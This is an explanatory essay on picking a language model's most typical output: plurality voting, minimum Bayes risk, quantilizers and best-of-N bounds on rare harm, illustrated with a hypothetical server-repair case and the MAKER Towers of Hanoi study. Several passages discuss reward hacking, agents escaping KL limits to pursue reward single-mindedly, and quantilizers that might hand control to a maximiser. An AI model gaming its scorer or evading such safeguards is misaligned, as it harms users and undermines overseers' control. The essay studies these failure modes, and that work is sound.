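# Choosing a Language Model's Most Typical Output: Protection Against Rare Harm and Loss of Unusual Correct Answers

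## What it means to choose a typical output

A large language model is a program that continues text. It picks each piece of text partly at random, so it usually produces different outputs when given the same prompt twice. Every product built on such a model therefore involves a choice, often not a deliberate one, about which possible output the user gets. The simplest policy is to return the first output. Another is to generate several and return the most typical, meaning the one that best resembles what the model usually produces for that prompt.

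Suppose a server's disk is full, although the files its administrator can see take up only half of it, and she asks a model what to do. The system samples eight answers. Six are differently worded advice to clear out old logs and caches. One is a command that would wipe the directory holding the company's database. The last is a diagnosis that somebody deleted a large file while a program still had it open, so the space will be freed only when that program restarts. This diagnosis is probably right, since it is the textbook explanation for the symptom. Clearing the logs would free a little space but leave the fault in place.

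Returning the most common answer removes both the database command and the diagnosis. Some argue that choosing typical outputs makes a system safer because rare harmful or erratic outputs never reach the user. A related idea from AI safety, the quantilizer, limits rare disasters by picking at random among the better-scoring actions in a trusted distribution instead of taking the top scorer. Others argue that the same filter discards new ideas and correct answers that appear in few samples. Both sides can be right about the same system, because counting how often an answer appears doesn't reveal why it is rare.

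### The output distribution

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: a token v gets exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output s, made of the tokens w₁ to w_T, for a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token:

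P(s | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(w_T | x, w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

These probabilities, taken over all possible outputs, are the output distribution. The outputs that each appear rarely make up its tail, and together they can account for a good deal of what the model produces. None of this involves truth. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses, no term in the training objective refers to the world, and a high probability means "typical, not correct". (For single strings even "typical" turns out to be too generous.)

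Most systems already favour common outputs before anyone compares finished answers. They usually do this through the temperature, a number T that divides every score before the softmax. At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared and rescaled, so a token with a one-in-ten chance against a single rival drops to about one in eighty. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Two other common settings exclude the least likely tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, object that such rules are myopic. They act on one token at a time, and a sequence of likely tokens can still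 be strange as a whole.

Alignment training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, also narrows the distribution. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that it cut the effective number of plausible next steps during generation by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the average surprise per token, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a second model gives it. After alignment training, short stories from one small model family became 7.0 to 9.2 percent less surprising, and those from another family 24 to 25 percent. A model's typical output therefore depends partly on its developer's choices about training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that bland output usually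 results from low temperature, greedy decoding and alignment training, and that the distribution the model learned from its corpus still contains the rarer material.

### Ways of choosing one output

The most literal way to pick a typical output is to find the most probable string, the mode of the distribution over strings. An exact search takes a lot of computation, so translation systems have long approximated it with beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial outputs and extends them token by token.

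A plurality vote, also known as self-consistency, doesn't require string probabilities. The system draws several samples, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. In the server example, it returns the advice about logs, which received six of the eight votes.

Long texts rarely match exactly, so minimum Bayes risk decoding compares them by similarity instead. It scores each sampled output against all the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity. If u(y, h) is the similarity of a candidate h to a sample y, and S is the number of samples, the rule picks the h that maximises (1/S) Σ u(y⁽ˢ⁾, h).

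Other methods ignore typicality and try to measure quality directly. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite for code, checks whether an output is correct. A reward model is a learned scorer that estimates how good an output is, and it can be wrong. Best-of-N, as defined in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so eight samples with p = 1/8 give a coverage of about 66%. Bay and Yearick (2026) strictly separate coverage from selection in *When More Sampling Hurts*, since a model can generate a correct answer that the system then fails to return.

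### Why the most probable string can be an odd one

When outputs are long, the most probable one is often not the most typical, as the example of a coin shows.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you flip it 100 times. Heads is more likely on every flip, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads, so getting exactly 60 heads is far more likely than getting 100. In about 97% of trials the number of heads falls between 50 and 70, and an all-heads run will practically never happen.

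Information theory calls the sequences that do happen the typical set. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) quotes the statistician Bob Carpenter's rough description of it as the place "where draws from a given distribution tend to lie". More exactly, every member has a probability close to 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the entropy of the distribution, the average of −log₂ P over its draws. For the 100 flips, H is about 97 bits, so 2⁻ᴴ is about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is the probability of any one sequence with 60 heads. The all-heads sequence is much more probable than that, so it lies far outside the set.

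Text behaves similarly. Ahmed and Singh recount earlier studies in which the perceived quality of generated text rose with its probability up to a point and then fell. The starkest case comes from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that always finds the most probable translation. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested it on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German system. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always for those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with ten candidates missed the most probable translation in 57.7% of cases, and its output was much better as a result. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap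 with a human translation, while the exact search scored 2.1.

A translation system's most probable output may not be typical of what it produces. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from systems translating between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. Depending on the language pair and test set, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. An output that appears about once in 1,000 samples, if at all, can still be the most probable one if every other possible translation is even less probable.

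*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can have the defect Stahlberg and Byrne found, so their reading of it as a serious failure of the translation models is too quick, or at least incomplete. In the paper's example, a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. If a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead of a good abstract, each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text ε/10. A bad text then becomes the mode once ε exceeds roughly 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, so one corrupted example in a trillion is far more than enough. With only 20 valid outputs, as for a short sentence to translate, ε would have to exceed one third. The more valid outputs there are, the less probability each one gets, and the more easily a single stock output can be more probable than any of them.

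Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. The raw LLaMA model's mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and chat. When the raw model's mode was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual request with a single answer, which fits the explanation.

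These figures are dated. They describe translation systems from 2019 and 2020 and small models from 2023, and the drop from LLaMA to Guanaco suggests that assistants with more training are less affected. But ranking candidate answers by string probability still partly favors outputs that are short or have few alternative wordings. The common fix is to divide the log-probability by the length. This deals with empty strings but, as Yoshida and colleagues note, it doesn't help with stock outputs of normal length, such as a copy of the input in place of a translation.

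The mode is sometimes better than a random sample, and these cases matter for the safety claim. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Its samples contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of every word is more likely than any misspelling. But if the same error recurs while correct answers take many forms, the error can be more probable than any one correct answer. No rule based on string probability can distinguish these two situations.

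### Strings, answers, meanings and actions

If someone instead counts heads and ignores their order, the most probable count is 60, which is also the most typical. The coin is the same, but all sequences with the same number of heads now count as one outcome.

The methods for picking a typical output all apply minimum Bayes risk, but they measure similarity differently. Eikema and Aziz observe that choosing the most probable string is minimum Bayes risk with a similarity of 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else. If similarity is instead 1 whenever two outputs reach the same final answer, the rule becomes a plurality vote. For translations and summaries, a graded measure of the overlap between texts is suitable.

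On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, all 1,000 translation samples differed from one another for between 52.1% and 87.3% of the sentences. For those sentences, a vote over exact strings is a thousand-way tie, so an empty translation, if there is one, ties with the rest. A similarity measure ranks it last because it resembles nothing else in the pool. Eikema and Aziz chose outputs by similarity using only 30 samples per sentence. On METEOR, another measure of agreement with a human translation, the chosen outputs averaged 28.8 across the test sets, against 22.4 for a single random sample and 28.6 for beam search, though beam search still scored higher between English and German. They add that "occasional pathologies in the set pose no threat", a modest claim of protection that depends on the pathologies being rare.

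A grouping can also be too coarse. The eight answers to the server administrator tie when grouped by exact wording. When they are grouped by meaning, the advice about logs and caches wins with six votes, and the other two answers get one each. But if the system groups them by kind of action, and puts everything that deletes files together, the winning group has seven of the eight answers, including the command that wipes the database. A system that returns a random member of the winning group would then send that command to the administrator one time in seven.

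From here on, we group outputs with the same meaning into one answer and call the most probable answer the mode. Two actions have the same meaning only if they have the same effect. Grouping is trivial for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For a program, a plan or an essay, someone has to decide which differences matter, and mistakes in that decision affect every vote.

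## Quantilization and its limit on rare harm

In the server example, a vote protects the administrator because the database command is rare. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, worked out in a 2016 paper how much protection rarity can give when a system is also meant to perform well. She was concerned with software that maximises a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Such formulas usually omit something their designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program that is built only to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

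A maximiser picks the action with the highest score, and the highest scores are often where the formula is most wrong. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works in four steps:

1. Start from a base distribution p, which gives each possible action a probability. It could, for instance, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, such as 0.01.
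4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If adding the last action would push the total probability above q, the quantilizer keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the base distribution allows.

Suppose the eight answers to the administrator are the whole base distribution, and q is 1/4. If the scorer ranks the diagnosis first and the advice about logs second, the quantilizer returns each of them half the time, while a vote always returns the advice about logs. But a scorer that counts only the disk space freed might rank the database command first. The quantilizer would then return that command half the time, although the model produced it in only one of the eight samples.

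### Why the bound holds

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer returns action a. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. Each action above the cutoff therefore gets Q(a) = p(a)/q. An action at the cutoff gets at most p(a)/q, and actions below it get zero. So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma.

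Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with the single condition that it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds however bad the scorer is, and it doesn't require anyone to know the cost function c, which can include harms no one has thought of.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If one base output in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer returns a disastrous output at most once in 10,000 draws on average. The bound reaches 100%, and so gives no guarantee, when one base output in a hundred is disastrous.

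The risk can also rise quickly as q falls. Suppose one base output in a thousand is harmful and the scorer ranks exactly those outputs highest. The quantilizer then returns a harmful output 1% of the time at q = 0.1, 10% of the time at q = 0.01, and every time at q = 0.001. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, cautions that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

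Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any rule whose cost guarantee holds for every possible cost function c. Such a rule cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because a cost function with all its harm on that action would break the guarantee. Utility is highest under this cap when the top-ranked actions get their full allowance until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization*, a later forum post by Carey, points out that this result rules out some natural compromises. For example, a system that maximises utility minus a penalty for improbable actions still tends to settle on one fixed action. If the actions form a continuum, each has a probability of zero, so there is no limit on the hidden cost.

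The random draw matters because scoring errors are unevenly distributed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Randomising helps because the wrong rewards tend to be in the states the agent prefers. It would achieve nothing if the wrong rewards were in randomly chosen states.

### Best-of-N and mode-picking compared

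Few deployed systems use a quantilizer, but many draw several samples and pick one, and a similar bound applies to them. If a system draws N independent outputs and U is the set of harmful outputs, it can return a harmful output only if at least one sample is in U. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p(U))ᴺ, which is at most N × p(U). This bound holds for any selection rule, even one that always picks the worst sample. With N = 100 and p(U) equal to one in a million, the limit is one in 10,000, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

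*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-N outputs. Let F(y) be the probability that a sample from the base model scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ, the chance that every sample scores no higher than y minus the chance that every sample scores lower. F and F⁻ differ by p(y) and neither is above 1, so this probability is at most N × p(y). Best-of-N therefore makes no output more than N times as likely, and in this respect it resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

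A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always returns something from the top 1% of the base distribution, while best-of-100 does so only 63% of the time. The difference nearly disappears higher up the ranking, where best-of-100 returns an output from the top 0.01% in 0.995% of cases, against 1% for the quantilizer. Both methods therefore raise the probability of a rare harmful output that scores extremely well by almost the same factor, and best-of-N gives up a little quality. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-100 beats a fresh base sample at most 99.0% of the time, and the figure for the quantilizer is 99.5%. One commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-N as simpler and almost as good, which seems fair.

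Best-of-N also stays closer to the base distribution on average. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For N = 100 that is 3.6, compared with 4.6 for the matching quantilizer. But for rare disasters, the largest ratio matters more than the average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give more weight to the largest ratio as their order increases. At infinite order the bound is log N, so an output can again become at most N times as likely.

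These limits restrict how often the scorer's mistakes can do damage, but they don't improve the scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-N would be the ideal strategy with a perfect reward model. With a poor reward model, best-of-N can fail through reward hacking, so some versions penalize atypical responses.

A system that always returns the mode m raises m's probability from p(m) to 1, a factor of 1/p(m). Because costs are never negative, p(m) × c(m) can't exceed the expected cost of the base distribution, so c(m) is at most that expected cost divided by p(m). For a short answer with 60% of the probability, the factor is 1.67, much lower than the 100 of a 0.01-quantilizer. Returning the mode also gives a stronger guarantee, because the mode can be harmful only if harmful outputs together have at least as much probability as the mode does. If the mode has 60%, any kind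 of harm that makes up less than 60% of the output never reaches the user.

For long texts the bound is useless. If the most probable essay has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, returning it every time could cause up to 10⁴⁰ times as much expected harm as sampling. The method itself is also unsafe, since the most probable output can still be rare and useless, such as an empty translation.

Choosing the most typical output is therefore only partly analogous to quantilization. A quantilizer chooses at random, so it may return something harmless even when its scorer is wrong, whereas a mode-picker whose mode is harmful returns it every time. A quantilizer also favours outputs that its scorer rates highly, so it can find the diagnosis of the deleted file that a vote would discard. Taylor's theorem supports mode-picking only where one answer has a substantial share of the probability, and even there it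 does not help find a better answer than the usual one.

### When harms and benefits are both hidden

The proof covers only harm. Suppose 1% of base outputs each do 100 units of good and another 1% each do 100 units of harm, and the scorer measures neither. The good and harm in the base distribution cancel out on average. If the scorer ranks the harmful outputs highest, a 0.01-quantilizer returns only those and does 100 units of harm every time. Expected harm has risen from 1 unit to 100, which is within the hundredfold increase the bound allows, but no good remains to offset it. Carey shows that a guarantee on overall performance needs an upper limit on hidden benefits. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution gives any guarantee.

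Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this score leaned forward and fell over. In another, a car between two hills scored points for being far to the right, and the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the higher-scoring part of a set of 380 to 3,835 human games, depending on the task, and did better than the maximisers in all three.

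The results were weaker against plain imitation of the human players. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so theory would have predicted the best result there. These were small experiments without language models, and they mostly show that a quantilizer trained on a few hundred examples can differ considerably from the ideal one in the proof.

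### Does more power bring equal danger?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that quantilizing adds little to the underlying generative model. A single sample from a model of good people is very unlikely to lead to a takeover of the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because the base distribution gives both outcomes a low probability. Lowering q makes both more likely. Improbable samples can also arise in strange ways, such as when the model simulates a deceptive AI that is posing as a brilliant biologist. Strong selection also takes many samples, since 100 samples provide only about 6.6 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 100) and a million provide about 20.

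One reply to the post is that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the model they sample from, and should instead be compared with a maximiser in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right. Good and harmful outputs also don't have to become more likely at the same rate. A scorer that ranks good solutions highly raises their probability by the full factor of 1/q, but it raises the probability of harmful outputs that much only if it wrongly ranks them highly too.

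The usefulness of quantilization therefore depends largely on how rare success is compared with disaster. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 tries and causes a disaster once in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer with a good scorer can solve the problem nearly every time while keeping the risk of disaster at or below one in ten million. If the model solves the problem only once in a billion tries, q has to be so small that the bound no longer limits the risk of disaster. Jermyn's objection is therefore strong for scientific breakthroughs but weak for everyday tasks that the model already does fairly often.

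Strange actions far outnumber ordinary ones, which raises doubt about whether the top 1% looks like normal behaviour. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* asks whether a superintelligence could fill the list with thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. It couldn't if the base distribution comes from human behaviour, because the quantilizer measures its top fraction by probability, not by number of actions. If a thousand variants have a combined base probability of one in a million, the chance of drawing any of them at q = 0.01 is at most 1 in 10,000.

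However, the trick works if the base distribution treats every possible action as equally likely, because each variant then adds to the total. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses quantilizers with this uniform base, alongside maximisers and rules that pick the best of several random draws. Staying close to a uniform base gives no protection, because it contains no information about what is normal.

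### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* states the bound in terms of error. If the scorer overestimates the value of actions by c on average under the trusted distribution, then it overestimates the actions picked by a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f by at most c/f on average. The survey also raises the question of where such a distribution comes from and how to estimate c. Estimating c is hard for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a model causes disasters less than once in a million outputs, a tester would need about three million independent samples without a disaster, and would have to recognise a disaster on sight.

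A language model trained on human text is the obvious candidate for the base. Jermyn suggests prompting it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but adds that a bad person who thinks he is good would also fit the description. Another worry, raised in the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, is that training data includes a lot of fiction, which skews the model's predictions of what people do. One commenter there thinks a language-model quantilizer should be easy to build now, while a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. It is easy to filter samples from an existing model but hard to show that the model was safe to begin with, although a bound that holds across several models could reduce the reliance on any one of them.

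The survey also objects that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI answers that handing control to a maximiser would be very unusual under a good base distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. This defence again depends on the quality of the base distribution.

### Many decisions in a row

The factor of 1/q applies to a single draw, but an agent makes many. Suppose the base model, when running the server, deletes the old backups in one run out of 100 and wipes the database in one run out of 100. If the two are independent, it does both in one run out of 10,000. If a separate 0.01-quantilizer makes each decision, and the scorer counts only free space, the agent can do both every time, which raises the factor from 100 to 10,000. For an agent that picks the best of four candidates at each of 100 steps,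 the bound on the factor is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

The problem goes away if the harms from separate decisions simply add up, because the total is then at most 1/q times the base total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to sequences of decisions, with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. But the assumption can fail, as in the server example, where losing either the database or the backups does no lasting harm unless the other is lost too. Sampling whole plans and quantilizing over those is safer because it keeps the factor at 100, but an agent can't easily do this when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

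### Staying close to an imitator

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question whether staying close to an imitator of trusted people gives any protection. They study agents that learn to maximise a reward under a limit on their KL divergence from the imitator, and describe quantilization as a closely related approach. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that averages over every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, giving more weight to hypotheses that are simpler and to those that predict the data better.

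The problem arises in new situations, such as when some simple event happens for the first time. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is a second one that predicts the same behaviour until the event occurs and single-minded pursuit of reward afterwards. Describing the second hypothesis takes only a limited number of extra bits, Δ, enough to specify the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. The imitator therefore has to give these second hypotheses at least about 2^(−Δ) of its total weight. Past data can't reduce that share, because they predicted all of it as well as the originals did. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward with a divergence of roughly Δ bits, even if the real people would never act that way. More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but extremely slowly.

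The quantilizer's bound has the same weakness, because p in the proof is the imitator's probability, not the people's. Suppose Δ is 20 bits, so that the imitator gives reckless pursuit of reward a chance of about one in a million. A single choice with q = 0.01 can raise that chance to at most one in 10,000. Three such choices in a row can multiply the original chance by a million, so the bound no longer gives any protection. The objection is therefore much more serious for a long-running agent than for a system that answers one question.

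The evidence from real systems is limited. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning while keeping it close to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and found that the agent exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviours. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the people it imitates would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version requires too much computation to run, and they had no way to test it. A mode-picker can do something similar with little computation. When no answer has a large share of the probability, 1/p(mode) is large, and the system can pass the question to a person.

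## How voting over repeated samples suppresses rare outputs

A system that always returned the mode, its most probable answer, would never return a harmful answer that was less probable. But it can't compute the mode exactly, because the same answer can end an enormous number of different texts, too many to add up their probabilities. Instead, it can estimate the mode by taking a plurality vote over N samples. With a limited number of samples, this estimate is sometimes wrong, and the user can then receive a rare answer.

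An answer can win the vote without a majority. *Slim-SC* (2025) explains that a correct answer with a probability below one half wins more reliably as the number of samples grows, provided it is more probable than any single wrong answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme case in which an answer that appears only 20% of the time wins because the other answers all differ from one another. *CITE* (2026), which develops statistical guarantees for such votes, notes that an earlier guarantee was stricter and required the leading answer to be more probable than all other answers combined.

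### A bound on the rare answer's chances

Suppose a common answer has probability a and a rare one has a smaller probability b. Let A and B be the number of times each appears in N independent samples. The vote can return the rare answer only if B is at least as large as A.

To bound the probability of that, give each sample a factor: t if it contains the rare answer, 1/t if it contains the common one, and 1 if it contains anything else, where t is some number above 1. The product of all the factors is t^(B − A), which is at least 1 whenever the rare answer ties or wins. A quantity that is never negative reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its average, so the average of this product is an upper limit on the rare answer's chances. Because the samples are independent, that average is

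(1 − a − b + bt + a/t)ᴺ

The expression is smallest at t = √(a/b), where bt and a/t both equal √(ab). This gives

P(B ≥ A) ≤ (1 − a − b + 2√(ab))ᴺ = (1 − (√a − √b)²)ᴺ

With a = 0.6, b = 0.02 and N = 16, the square roots are about 0.775 and 0.141, the squared difference is 0.401, and the bound is 0.599¹⁶, or about 0.03%. This is about five times the exact value of roughly 0.005%. A single draw returns the rare answer 2% of the time. Best-of-16 with a scorer that always ranks the rare answer first returns it whenever it appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The same 16 samples can therefore make the rare answer at least 70 times less likely than a single draw does if the system votes, or about 14 times more likely if it uses this scorer.

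*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the same quantity in the form −log(1 − (√a − √b)²), the rate at which the bound shrinks with each sample. Here each additional sample cuts the bound by about 40%.

The bound compares one pair of answers at a time, so voting can suppress many scattered answers even when they are frequent in total, but it is poor at removing a single answer that the model produces nearly as often as its usual one. Suppose the remaining 40% consists of 20 different answers with 2% each. The sum of their individual bounds limits the chance that any of them ties or beats the common answer in 16 samples to at most about 0.6%. If a single answer has the whole 40%, voting needs many more samples to separate the two. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* uses this 60–40 case as an illustration. A majority vote over five samples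 returns the more common answer 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 samples does so only 85% of the time.

### When the rare answer is harmful, and when it is correct

Suppose the server administrator's model recommends clearing out old logs 60% of the time and the command that wipes the database 2% of the time. If 100,000 administrators each receive one sampled answer, about 2,000 of them get the command. If each receives the winner of a vote over 16 samples, at most 28 do. If a scorer instead picks from the 16 samples based only on disk space freed, it chooses the command whenever it appears, and about 27,600 administrators get it.

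The 2% answer could instead be the correct diagnosis, that a program is holding a deleted file open. With every other number unchanged, a single draw would give the diagnosis to 2,000 administrators, and voting would give it to at most 28. A scorer that recognises the diagnosis would give it to 27,600. Voting is therefore the worst method here, although it was the best in the first case. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because it contains only a, b and N, none of which depends on what the answers do.

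Drawing more samples widens the gap. With N = 64, the chance that at least one sample gives the diagnosis rises from 28% to 73%, while the chance that the diagnosis ties or wins the vote drops below one in 100 trillion.

One possible remedy is to give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* illustrates the potential gain with an imaginary oracle that counts every correct answer twice. In the 60–40 case, this would raise the accuracy of a five-sample vote from 68% to 91%. Real confidence signals are much less informative than this oracle. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain vote after statistical correction. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they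 differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. A rare correct answer generally needs support from outside the model, such as a verifier, to be chosen.

### A million steps without an error

Voting is most useful in long tasks, where small risks accumulate. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, and at each one the ordinary action has a probability of 60% and a harmful one 2%. If the agent samples once per decision, it has an 87% chance of taking at least one harmful action. If it votes over 16 samples before each action, that chance is at most about 2.8%. Choosing by score instead of by vote can raise the probability of the harmful action at every step.

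*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes step-by-step voting much further. Its system, MAKER, was developed at the University of Texas at Austin and a laboratory at the technology company Cognizant. MAKER solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

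Earlier experiments had asked reasoning models to write out the whole solution in one go. Meyerson and colleagues report that success rates were high up to five or six disks and then plummeted to zero. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, puts the collapse at about eight. Any model that makes occasional mistakes will eventually reach such a limit. With 99% accuracy per move, the probability of a perfect 20-disk solution is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷.

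MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a complete strategy. Under this strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it. Otherwise, the model should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the program inserts into the prompt for the next call. The prompt never includes the long history of earlier moves, which might confuse the model.

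#### The voting rule

The number of samples isn't fixed in advance. For each move, the system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest, there is a short way to work out how often the correct one wins. Every sequence of votes in which it wins has k more correct votes than wrong ones. Swapping the two kinds of vote turns it into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and changes its probability by a factor of exactly ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

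pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each sample is correct 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the odds that the correct answer wins are 99ᵏ to 1, so each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 decisions right is the probability of getting one right, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Expected wrong decisions in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
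|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 takes a third more samples and makes success nearly certain, where before the model would probably fail. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of only one more vote for the same reliability, which is why Meyerson and colleagues find that the required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even a model with 90% accuracy per step could complete the puzzle about 98% of the time with k = 8.

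These figures depend on splitting the task into small steps. If one call had to produce many moves, two responses would count as the same answer only if every move matched, and matches would become rare. Under the paper's cost formula, the whole run would be 2.7 times as expensive if each call produced 100 moves and about 23,000 times as expensive if each produced 1,000, assuming 99% accuracy per move and a constant k.

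#### Discarding suspicious responses

MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, treating both as signs of confusion, and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model which makes an early mistake often contradicts itself at length. In one such response, the model treated a disk beneath the smallest one as free to move, counted three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

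Responses of ordinary length were wrong about once in 1,000 times, while those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. The length limit therefore discards mostly correct answers. This does no harm here, because a new sample is easy to generate and will probably contain the same correct answer. A filter that removes unusually long reasoning could do much more harm on a problem where only the long attempts succeed.

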